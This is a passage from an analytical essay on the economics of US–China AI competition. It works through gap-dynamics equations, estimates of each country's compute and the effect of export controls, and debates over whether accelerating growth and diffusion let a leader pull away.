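At parity this leaves ν − a, which is negative if the leader is slower than the follower. The RAND equations could represent this with a negative φ, but Sytsma's range excludes negative values. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace, so the leader would have to slow down a great deal to be overtaken. A leader that uses 0.86% of its compute for capability research, instead of the usual 50%, still stays ahead. If the leader uses 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

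### A follower that starts ahead in deployment

The proof covers only a leader that starts level or ahead on every measure. If each country starts ahead on some measure, either can end up ahead under the equations. This mixed start is closer to how many people describe the two countries. JPMorganChase describes American strategy as concentrated at the frontier and Chinese strategy as increasingly centred on deployment at scale. The simulations don't include the route that Sytsma describes in an essay about the report, in which China's capacity for large-scale deployment and infrastructure could give it an advantage without frontier models.

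The example below is ours, not Sytsma's, and its numbers are illustrative. The leader starts with a technology gap of +0.5, which makes its labour 65% more productive. The follower starts ahead in deployment, with a gap of −0.4, so that people and AI together supply 49% more labour per head there. Both gaps fade at 0.1 a year (λ_x and λ_z are −0.1), β is 0.4 and ρ is 0.1. Capital adjusts fast, hardware is plentiful, and any outside head start is over. The equations then have an exact solution:

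Δx = −0.15 × e^(0.1t) + 0.65 × e^(−0.3t)

Δz = −0.075 × e^(0.1t) − 0.325 × e^(−0.3t)

With fast capital, the income gap is the sum of the two.

| Year | Technology | Deployment | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader ahead by 65% | Follower ahead by 49% | Leader ahead by 11% |
| 1 | Leader ahead by 37% | Follower ahead by 38% | Follower ahead by 1% |
| 5 | Follower ahead by 11% | Follower ahead by 22% | Follower ahead by 35% |
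| 10 | Follower ahead by 46% | Follower ahead by 25% | Follower ahead by 81% |
| 20 | Follower has 3 times as much | Follower ahead by 74% | Follower has 5.3 times as much |

The follower passes the leader in income after about 0.9 years and in technology after about 3.7 years. It passes in income early because its deployment lead cancels most of the leader's technology lead at the start. It begins with much worse technology but overtakes by learning from use. With slow capital, it would pass the leader later in income but at the same time in technology.

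The follower's deployment lead shrinks for several years before it grows again, because the leader's better technology attracts more users at first. If the follower doesn't improve its own technology in time, it loses the deployment lead as well.

### The rule behind the result

When both gaps fade at the same rate d, one weighted sum decides who ends up ahead:

S = √ρ × Δx + √β × Δz

To see why, multiply the technology equation by √ρ and the deployment equation by √β, and add them. The result simplifies to

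dS/dt = (√(β × ρ) − d) × S

S therefore grows or shrinks by a constant percentage and can't change sign. Subtracting the equations shows that the difference, √ρ × Δx − √β × Δz, shrinks at the rate d + √(β × ρ), which is always faster than S changes. Once the difference is negligible relative to S, both gaps have the same sign as S. The leader therefore ends up ahead in both technology and deployment if S is positive, and the follower does if S is negative. In the example, S is 0.316 × 0.5 − 0.632 × 0.4, or about −0.095, so the follower ends up ahead in both.

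The rule can also be written as the deployment lead that the follower needs:

follower's deployment lead > leader's technology lead × √(ρ / β)

Both leads are in log units. The more a country learns from deployment (β), the smaller the lead the follower needs. A higher ρ hurts the follower because it helps the leader turn better technology into wider use. The ratio of ρ to β therefore determines who wins, and whether the winner's lead keeps growing depends on how the product of ρ and β compares with the decay rate.

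### When a deployment lead is too small

With the numbers above, the follower needs a deployment lead of more than 0.25, or 28% more labour per head. If its lead is only 0.2, or 22%, the leader's income lead narrows from 35% to 19% over five and a half years. But by then the follower has lost its deployment lead, and by year 20 the leader is 74% richer. Anyone who stopped the simulation after five years would probably conclude, wrongly, that the follower was steadily catching up.

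The next table changes one assumption of the original example at a time and keeps the follower's deployment lead at 0.4.

| Assumption changed | Deployment lead needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 (28%) | Follower overtakes and its lead grows |
| β and ρ swapped | 1.0 (172%) | Leader is 28 times as rich by year 20 |
| Both gaps fade at 0.3 a year | 0.25 (28%) | Follower overtakes, leads by at most 12%, then its lead fades |
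| Technology lead feeds itself (λ_x = 0.1) | 0.404 (50%) | Leader stays ahead in technology, narrowly |
| The same, but stronger (λ_x = 0.5) | 0.83 (128%) | Leader stays ahead in technology |

In the third row the follower overtakes on exactly the same dates as before, because the decay rate affects both gaps equally. The last two rows need a more general rule, since the gaps no longer fade at the same rate. The outcome then depends on the sign of

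ρ × Δx + (g − λ_x) × Δz

where g is the larger solution of the earlier growth equation, (g − λ_x) × (g − λ_z) = β × ρ. A technology lead that feeds itself makes g − λ_x smaller, and so gives deployment less weight. Sytsma uses a λ_x of 0.1 to illustrate an intelligence explosion, and even that mild value is just enough to stop the follower in this example.

The original example favors the follower because it sets β at four times ρ. Nobody has measured either value. If both are drawn evenly from Sytsma's range of 0 to 1, with equal decay rates, the follower's lead of 0.4 is enough to overtake in 32% of draws, though this figure, like Sytsma's percentages, isn't a probability.

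A head start could also reverse the result. In the illustrative scenarios, Sytsma gives the leader a push of 0.5 a year in every gap for six months. That would add roughly 0.25 to both the technology and deployment gaps, enough to make S positive.

A large lead in adoption may also have little effect on the outcome, because Δz compares all the labour in the two economies, including people's, and AI may do only a small part of it. If the leader's AI does a tenth as much work as its people, the follower's AI would have to do about 41% as much as its people to reach the required 28%, roughly four times the leader's share. If it did only 20% as much, twice the leader's share, the follower would have a deployment lead of 9%, far too little against a 65% lead in technology.

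### When hardware limits only the leader

Everything so far assumes that the follower has enough hardware to run the AI it wants to use. The RAND equations include a hardware limit, but it doesn't affect a follower that leads in deployment and trails in hardware. For that follower, Δz is negative and Δh is positive. The brake applies only when Δz exceeds Δh, so it stays off. Learning depends on the smaller of the two, which is Δz. In the example, the follower therefore overtakes on the same dates however large the leader's hardware lead is.

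This makes little sense for a follower short of compute, because the equations track only gaps. Suppose the leader wants to deploy 100 units of AI labour and has hardware for 200, while the follower wants to deploy 150 and has hardware for 100. If these amounts are all the labour in each economy, Δz is −0.41 and Δh is +0.69, so the follower gets its full deployment lead in the model. But the true gap is zero, because the leader wants to run only 100 units and the follower has hardware for only 100.

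Sytsma explains the limit as the smaller of the deployment a country wants and the hardware it has. Applying that limit to each country separately would give the right answer here, but the model instead takes the smaller of two gaps between the countries. This causes no error when the leader is ahead in everything, but it gives the wrong answer when the follower leads in deployment.

If the follower's hardware can run no more AI than the leader already runs, the follower no longer overtakes the leader in technology. It learns no more from use than the leader does, so the technology gap may shrink toward zero but can't turn negative. The result is the same if Sytsma's limit is mirrored so that the follower's deployment lead counts only up to its hardware lead. The mirrored limit also makes the follower's hardware shortage permanent in the model, because the leader stays richer and keeps buying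 more hardware.

With a hardware lead as large as its deployment lead, the follower overtakes on the original dates even under the mirrored limit. (This assumes that hardware gaps also fade at 0.1 a year and that μ is 0.05.)

The mirrored limit may be too strict. A follower that runs more AI than the leader must already have enough hardware to do so, perhaps because it uses smaller models or keeps its chips busier. A milder version counts the follower's existing deployment lead in full and applies only the brake, which pulls the deployment gap towards the hardware gap at the rate τ. The table shows our results for the original example with the hardware gap held constant.

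| Brake (τ) | Hardware | Follower passes in income | Follower passes in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | After 0.9 years | After 3.7 years |
| 0.1 | Equal | After 1.6 years | After 4.9 years |
| 0.1 | Leader has 22% more | Never, but comes within 2% | Never, but comes within 5% |
| 0.2 | Equal | Never | Never |

With equal hardware, the follower overtakes only if τ is below about 0.195, which covers about an eighth of Sytsma's range. Even at the bottom of that range, a modest hardware lead keeps the leader in front. These results hold the hardware gap constant, so they leave out investment from income, which would help whichever country is richer at the time.

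These results give some support to Sytsma's remark about China, which was about infrastructure as well as deployment. In these equations, a deployment lead can make up for worse technology, but seldom for both worse technology and a shortage of hardware.

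## How far does a shortage of compute hold a follower back?

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can probably train a model nearly as good as the leader's best, but it can't run nearly as many copies unless each copy needs far less compute. The RAND model uses a single hardware gap for both training and running models.

### From chips to capability

The compute used to train a model is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity used for useful work, times the length of the run. Labs also need compute for experiments, in which researchers train many smaller models to find out which methods work before committing to a large run.

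Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. If the leader uses 5 units for its largest training run, the follower can match that run by using half of its compute. The follower then has 5 units left for experiments, other models and paying customers, while the leader has 95, or 19 times as much.

A follower with less compute can run fewer experiments, which slows its research. In Gan's model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good researchers progresses at 32% of the leader's pace through its own research. To match the leader's pace, it must get the rest of its progress from diffusion.

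### From chips to agents

The number of agents a country can run at once is

A = s × K / q

K is the number of operations per second that its chips deliver in practice, s is the share of them that runs agents, and q is what one agent needs. As a rule of thumb, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes two operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 200 billion operations for each one, so an agent producing 50 tokens a second needs 10 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that most estimates use as their unit, can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves a fifth of that, one chip runs 40 agents and a million chips run 40 million. (These numbers are illustrative, and a larger model would cut the total in proportion.)

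With a tenth of the compute and the same share of it running agents, the follower needs models that do the same work with a tenth of the compute. The required efficiency changes a great deal with what the follower is trying to match:

| What the follower does with a tenth of the compute | How many times more efficient its models must be |
|---|---|
| Runs as many agents, with the same share of compute | 10 |
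| Runs as many agents, using 80% of its compute against the leader's 50% | 6.25 |
| Runs 149.5 million agents against 44.5 million, as in Qian and Liu | 34 |
| Runs as many agents per worker, with 770 million workers against 159 million | 48 |

The second row is the cheapest, but it leaves the follower with 20% of its compute for research while the leader keeps 50%, putting the follower at a 25 to 1 disadvantage in research. Qian and Liu add agents without adding chips, and the third row shows how much that leaves out.

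The follower can also use weaker models, which need less compute. If the compute needed for a given standard of work fell threefold every year, it would fall tenfold in about two years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could then run as many copies of a model with two-year-old capability as the leader runs of its newest model. The leader could also run these weaker models with less compute, but it would choose to do so only where they were good enough.

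How fast a chip runs a model depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data, as well as its operations per second. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it often waits for the data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300. The Nvidia chip is 6.75 times as fast at low-precision arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Comparing arithmetic speed alone therefore overstates the difference between these two chips when they are running agents.

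### How much compute each country has

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, projected in late 2026 that the top five American developers would have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers. Its ratio for the two countries as a whole is about 8 to 1. The ratio between developers matters more for frontier research, while the national ratio matters more for how many AI agents each economy can run.

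ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar result by adding up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made domestically or used remotely. It converts them all into H100-equivalents by comparing their arithmetic speed with an H100's.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
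| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for imports and Chinese-made chips come mostly from sales data and company reports, while those for recent smuggling and remote access come from Monte Carlo simulations. News of a single smuggling case raised the median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, also arrives at 2.8 million, by estimating the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its author calls this method less precise, so the close match is partly luck.

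ChinaTalk sets the 2.8 million against a world total of about 20 million. If the United States had all the rest, which overstates its share, its lead would be about 6 to 1. The production of new chips is more lopsided than the existing stock. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, with about a seventh of the performance per chip. Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, which is more than the earlier world total. Adding the two companies' output to ChinaTalk's figures raises the ratio from 6 to 1 to about 11 to 1. This calculation leaves out Chinese imports and rentals during the year, as well as Google's and Amazon's chips, but it shows how a ratio near 10 to 1 can be right for late 2026 when older counts gave a lower one.

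The unit used to measure compute also affects the result. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and which have slow arithmetic but fast memory. ChinaTalk counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents but says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total for running models to about 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

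### Chips made in China

Memory limits Chinese chip production more than the processors do. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in 2025 that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else. Each die needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to produce in quantity. Huawei relied largely on stockpiled and smuggled parts in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

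Epoch AI projects that if Huawei relies on Chinese suppliers, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory of this kind will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. These changes would almost cancel out, leaving Huawei's output at around 1% of Nvidia's. China's outlook is better for running agents, where memory matters more.

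Earlier forecasts also show a widening gap. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated Huawei's computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under production assumptions it considered very aggressive. These percentages don't compare China with the United States, because other Chinese firms also make chips and Nvidia sells around the world.

Electricity probably isn't holding China back. The roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country would draw about 2.5 gigawatts if they were H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, but even several times that amount is small for a country with over 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity. Power may be a harder problem for the leader, because Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 would need roughly 12 gigawatts of new supply at about 2 kilowatts each, and much of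 that has to come from American grids.

### Export controls as an input

A model needs a number for how many chips the follower gets, and the export rules are a poor guide to it. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. It caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. A modeller who used the cap as an input would have given China a large supply of Nvidia's H200s, but according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia was still struggling to ship them.

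Export bans are just as unreliable, because restricted chips still reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.1 million H100s, ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Much of that gap has causes other than smuggling, because China records imports by where they were made, Taiwan records exports by where they are first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues infer the presence of AI chips from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit.

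Renting compute was legal until November 2026, because the rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need one.

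If the rule ended all remote access, China would lose about 36% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates it has access to. By the square-root rule, its own research would slow by about 20%. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs could use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over such long distances causes delays. But Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Anthropic. Distance matters little when all the chips in a training run are in the same place.

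### Ten times as many AI workers

Lennart Heim made the best-known argument about compute and deployment in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Labs use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country short of chips can still produce a competitive model, but it can't run AI at scale. Heim compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on compute. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could field about ten times as many, and the extra growth and innovation would compound over time.

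Heim assumes that export controls leak but still slow a whole industry. The argument doesn't depend on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model), because even if Chinese labs copied everything, they would still lack the chips to run it. The "10 times" figure is a round number. The chart in the same commentary shows the United States with 77% of the world's compute and China with 12%, or about 6 to 1. Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but in late 2026 they were still some months behind.

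In Qian and Liu's Model 4, ten times as many agents produce only about 3.9 times as much AI output if capital is unchanged, because each additional agent has less capital to work with. American chips also serve customers worldwide, so a national ratio overstates how many agents work in the American economy. I think a weaker form of Heim's argument still holds despite both objections, as long as models on the two sides need similar amounts of compute for the same work.

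### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028* (May 2026), a paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also treats compute as decisive for capability. It describes two possible worlds but gives no equations or probabilities.

In the first, the United States acts against smuggling, offshore data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment, and disrupts distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the second, the loopholes stay open or controls loosen, and distillation continues. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting them faster. (Anthropic's introduction to the paper says that in this scenario Chinese firms are "even overtaking America", but the scenario itself doesn't go that far on capability.)

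Because the scenarios change controls and distillation together, they can't show which matters more. Gan's diffusion equation gives a rough idea. If the leader advances at a constant pace and the follower differs only in research compute, the follower's lag settles at

lag = (1 − 1/√k) / δ

where k is the leader's compute divided by the follower's and δ is Gan's monthly rate of diffusion, 10.6%. The first and last ratios below come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which estimated how much compute each country would gain in 2026 under different export policies. They would apply to the whole stock only if the policy lasted for years.

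| Compute ratio | Export policy | Lag, normal diffusion | Lag, diffusion halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | Nvidia sells China its B30A, a cut-down version of a leading chip | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| 10 to 1 | Roughly the position in late 2026 | 6.5 months | 12.9 months |
| 31 to 1 | No exports and no smuggling | 7.7 months | 15.5 months |

In this equation, the lag depends more on diffusion than on compute. Even a follower that did no research would settle 9.4 months behind if diffusion continued at its normal rate, so a chip ban alone could not produce Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months. If the leader has 10 times the follower's compute, diffusion must slow by almost half to produce a 12-month lag, and by nearly three quarters to produce a 24-month lag. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States 11 times China's compute, but that would make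 the lag only a few days longer than it is at 10 times.

The equation probably understates how much compute matters, though. Anthropic points out that distillation itself takes chips, and that AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors, so a lead in compute could help the leader pull further ahead. Gan's rate of diffusion is only illustrative, and much diffusion happens through published research and people changing jobs, which would continue if distillation stopped.

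Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it proposes. Chinese models compete with Claude, often at lower prices, and Anthropic wants the government to promote American AI abroad and help it stop rivals from training on Claude's outputs. It also buys large numbers of the chips that China would otherwise bid for. Its compute figures are reasonably reliable because outside researchers produced them. Its claim that distillation keeps Chinese labs close has weaker support, because Anthropic quotes people in China who say so but doesn't estimate how many months of progress distillation provides.

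### Why the limit may be weaker

Brookings accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute alone decided the outcome. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Brookings argues that China is mostly competing on model efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical economy. Many useful tasks don't need the best model, and a follower that focuses on those tasks gets more from each chip.

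Scarcity might also produce the efficiency it requires. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, the 2022 export ban pushed Chinese researchers to innovate out of necessity and to stop relying on Nvidia. Since ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the ban, it's difficult to tell how much of the burst of work came from lost chips and how much from the new race. (Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest here as well.)

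Efficiency gains are an unreliable way to catch up because the leader can copy them. If both countries halve the compute each agent needs, the leader still has 10 times as many agents. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that algorithmic secrets leak too quickly for either side to build a large advantage, and that finding new algorithms also takes compute. Open models make copying easier because anyone can study and run them. But they let the follower spread its models abroad without using its own compute, since foreign users run them on their own chips.

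Domestic chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. DoNews' *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports a plan to buy 50,000 chips from the Chinese maker Iluvatar to run the chatbot Doubao, but says that domestic chips have only a marginal role in training. Price may also make domestic chips more competitive for running models. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI also found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

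### What would settle it

The November rule is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule was issued. If compute is what holds Chinese labs back, the models they train after the February 2027 deadline should fall further behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests they may. A steady lag would be evidence that compute isn't the main limit, provided that Chinese labs lost access to the chips and didn't replace them with smuggled ones. But American labs are also trying to stop distillation, so we couldn't tell from a wider lag alone which measure had caused it.

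Separating the two would take a different test. Researchers could train otherwise identical models, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and measure how much extra compute the second needs to match the first.

For deployment, the most useful figure would be how much compute Chinese and American models each use to complete the same tasks on the same chips. If Chinese models needed about a tenth as much, that would largely cancel China's compute shortage, at least until American labs copied the methods. If they needed half as much, the United States could still run about five times as many agents.

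## What happens to the gap if economic growth itself keeps accelerating?

If every economy's growth rate rises with its own size, the largest economy pulls away, and a smaller one can overtake it only by growing faster from the start. Tom Davidson makes this argument in his August 2025 Forethought essay, then weakens it considerably by noting that followers can copy what the leader invents. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes a gap that opens even when followers are free to copy. In its main scenario, the gap stops widening once the followers have automated too.

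### Growth that depends on size

Davidson expects growth to accelerate after AGI because a country could then turn output into labour. It would spend its income on AI systems and robots, which would produce more income to spend on more of them. (Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.) The essay gives each economy the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

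Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a growth constant, the same for every country. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is current output. In the RAND model a lead has to reinforce itself through technology, deployment or hardware, but here the larger economy grows faster simply because it is larger.

Suppose the leader starts at 30, the follower starts at 20, and k is 0.001.

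| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader ÷ follower | Growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 3% and 2% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 | 4.3% and 2.5% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 | 7.5% and 3.3% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 30% and 5% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 | 300% and 5.9% |

The follower reaches every level of output 16.7 years after the leader did. The ratio between their outputs grows because output increases by a larger factor over the same number of years as growth accelerates. In Davidson's own example, a leader that is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output later doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in 14 years, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

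Growth can't follow this curve forever, because the leader's output in the table would become infinite four months after year 33. At best, the curve describes a period of acceleration that ends at some physical limit.

### When a smaller economy can still overtake

A follower might have a better growth constant than the leader, for example because it invests more of its income. Write k_F and F₀ for the follower's constant and starting size, and k_L and L₀ for the leader's. Taking one over both sides of Davidson's equation turns the curve into a straight line:

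1/Y = 1/Y₀ − k × t

The two economies are equally large when their lines cross, which happens after

T = (1/F₀ − 1/L₀) / (k_F − k_L)

The crossing has to come before the leader's output becomes infinite, at 1 / (k_L × L₀). Requiring T to be smaller than that, and simplifying, leaves

k_F × F₀ > k_L × L₀

Each side is a country's growth rate at the start. The follower in the table is two thirds of the leader's size, so its constant must be more than 1.5 times the leader's. With a constant 1.4 times the leader's, it starts with 2.8% growth against the leader's 3% and falls further behind every year. With 1.6 times, it starts at 3.2% and overtakes the leader.

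Waiting makes the condition harder to meet. If the follower improves its constant only in year 20, when the leader is 2.25 times as large, it needs more than 2.25 times the leader's constant. If it waits until year 30, it needs more than six times the leader's constant. Under exponential growth, a follower that gains its advantage late still overtakes the leader, but later.

On an S-curve, early growth rates don't affect which country ends up ahead. Suppose two countries follow the same S-curve, but one starts five years later. At first, the late starter might produce less than a quarter as much as the other, but both end up at the same ceiling. If the late starter's ceiling were 20% higher, it would end up 20% ahead.

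| Type of growth | What the follower needs to overtake | Starting at two thirds of the leader's size |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Any lasting advantage in growth rate | Growth of 3.2% against 3% takes 203 years |
| Accelerating with size | A higher growth rate at the start | The same starting rates take 28 years |
| S-curve | A higher ceiling | The ceilings decide, whatever the starting sizes |

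Davidson expects growth to follow something like an S-curve, accelerating and then levelling off. A leader with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. But the leader could make its lead permanent by taking a larger share of the resources that limit output. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while ahead would stay ahead after everyone had the same technology.

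### Davidson's four objections

Davidson raises four objections to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others together.

Countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A single country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States that far, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is loose, since Britain went from 1% to 8% over four centuries and never came near half. An alliance could reach half more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% of world output, but losing any one of them would take the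 alliance below half.

**Self-sufficiency.** No country can make advanced chips alone, and cutting off trade would mean rebuilding whole industries. Davidson replies that if everyone lost two-thirds of their output, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. If output doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. But this reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost only one-third of theirs, its share would drop to 43%, and the others would outgrow it.

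**Diffusion.** Followers can copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance, and rivals can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. For example, American companies would profit most from their AI systems by having them tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson can imagine a small group doing so after a coup, or an American-led alliance extending today's chip controls so that it can outgrow authoritarian countries.

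If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. That precedent might make potential members refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might make promises enforceable, and that a single country's government could stop half the country from breaking away. Some groups might also take the risk.

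### Would secrecy stop diffusion?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is the main critic of Davidson's view of diffusion. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) had already argued that research could become 10 to 100 times faster while leaks and spying stayed close to their present rate, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

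Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), because a lead can grow in ideas while it shrinks in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and the follower finds 100 a year, the lead is one year. If the leader later has 150 and the follower finds 1,000 a year, the lead is less than two months. When nobody publishes, the lead in time stays constant, as on Davidson's curve. But when the leader takes 90% of its new ideas from public research, faster progress shrinks the lead in time sharply. Secrecy helps a leader most if it does much of the relevant research itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company doing 30% of that research at the start would probably be doing enough.

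In the online discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argued that if the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product, and it would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues. He added that sales and publications probably spread more technology than spies do.

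Kokotajlo was thinking of followers without comparable AI, and Davidson of countries with good AI of their own or access to somebody else's. In the Nelson–Phelps equation, the gap depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. With the numbers used earlier, the frontier settles 25% above the follower, and it still does if AI makes both 100 times as fast. If only invention speeds up, the frontier settles at 26 times the follower's level. The follower's lag still falls from 11 years to about 20 months, but the frontier grows 26-fold in those 20 months.

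Cunningham (2026) considers slow adoption when potential output doubles every year. A country that closes only 3.5% of the gap to its potential each year will soon be doubling its output every year as well. Slow adopters would therefore grow about as fast as everyone else, but their output would be only about a twentieth of its potential under these assumptions.

Davidson accepted that a follower whose AI was six months behind might copy too slowly during a rapid burst of software progress, when six months could mean a millionfold difference in effective computing power. But he expected others to get about equally good AI once the burst ended, and thought they could catch up if factories and robots still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world economy by then.

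The disagreement then depends on how fast physical capital can grow. To go from a quarter of the world's capital to more than half within a six-month lead, the leader would have to double its stock about every four months, even if nobody else built anything. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which is too slow, but thinks it could be shorter after a further burst of software progress.

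### How costs set the date of automation

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives the equations behind the Coefficient Giving post. In the model, an economy consists of many tasks, and a firm automates a task as soon as a machine costs no more than the people doing it. Machine costs fall by the same percentage each year in every country, but countries automate at different dates because their starting costs differ.

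In the post's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year can replace a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle or $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. A Seattle employer would buy it now. If its cost halved every three years, an employer in Lilongwe should wait about 14 years, until it was cheaper than a local worker. But wages exaggerate the difference in what the same work costs, because workers in poor countries often have less equipment and get less done. If the robot did the work of five people in Lilongwe, the wait would be only seven years. Expensive credit, power cuts and a shortage of engineers would lengthen it.

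The general formula for the follower's lag is

D = h × log₂(follower's cost ratio / leader's cost ratio)

where h is the number of years in which machine costs halve, and the cost ratio is what a machine costs divided by what people cost for the same work. If the follower's ratio is ten times the leader's and h is three years, D is about ten years. The difficulty of the task cancels out, so the follower automates every task the same number of years late.

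Latham-Proença also uses ten years as the central estimate, based mainly on Comin and Mestieri's historical research on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after fast ones, and then used them less intensively. The ten-year estimate therefore depends on a judgement about how much to add to that lag for weaker use, and Latham-Proença also takes 15 and 20 years seriously. The IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) likewise concludes that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends more on capacity than on access.

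### How wide the gap becomes

Automation speeds up growth in this model by removing a bottleneck. Output is

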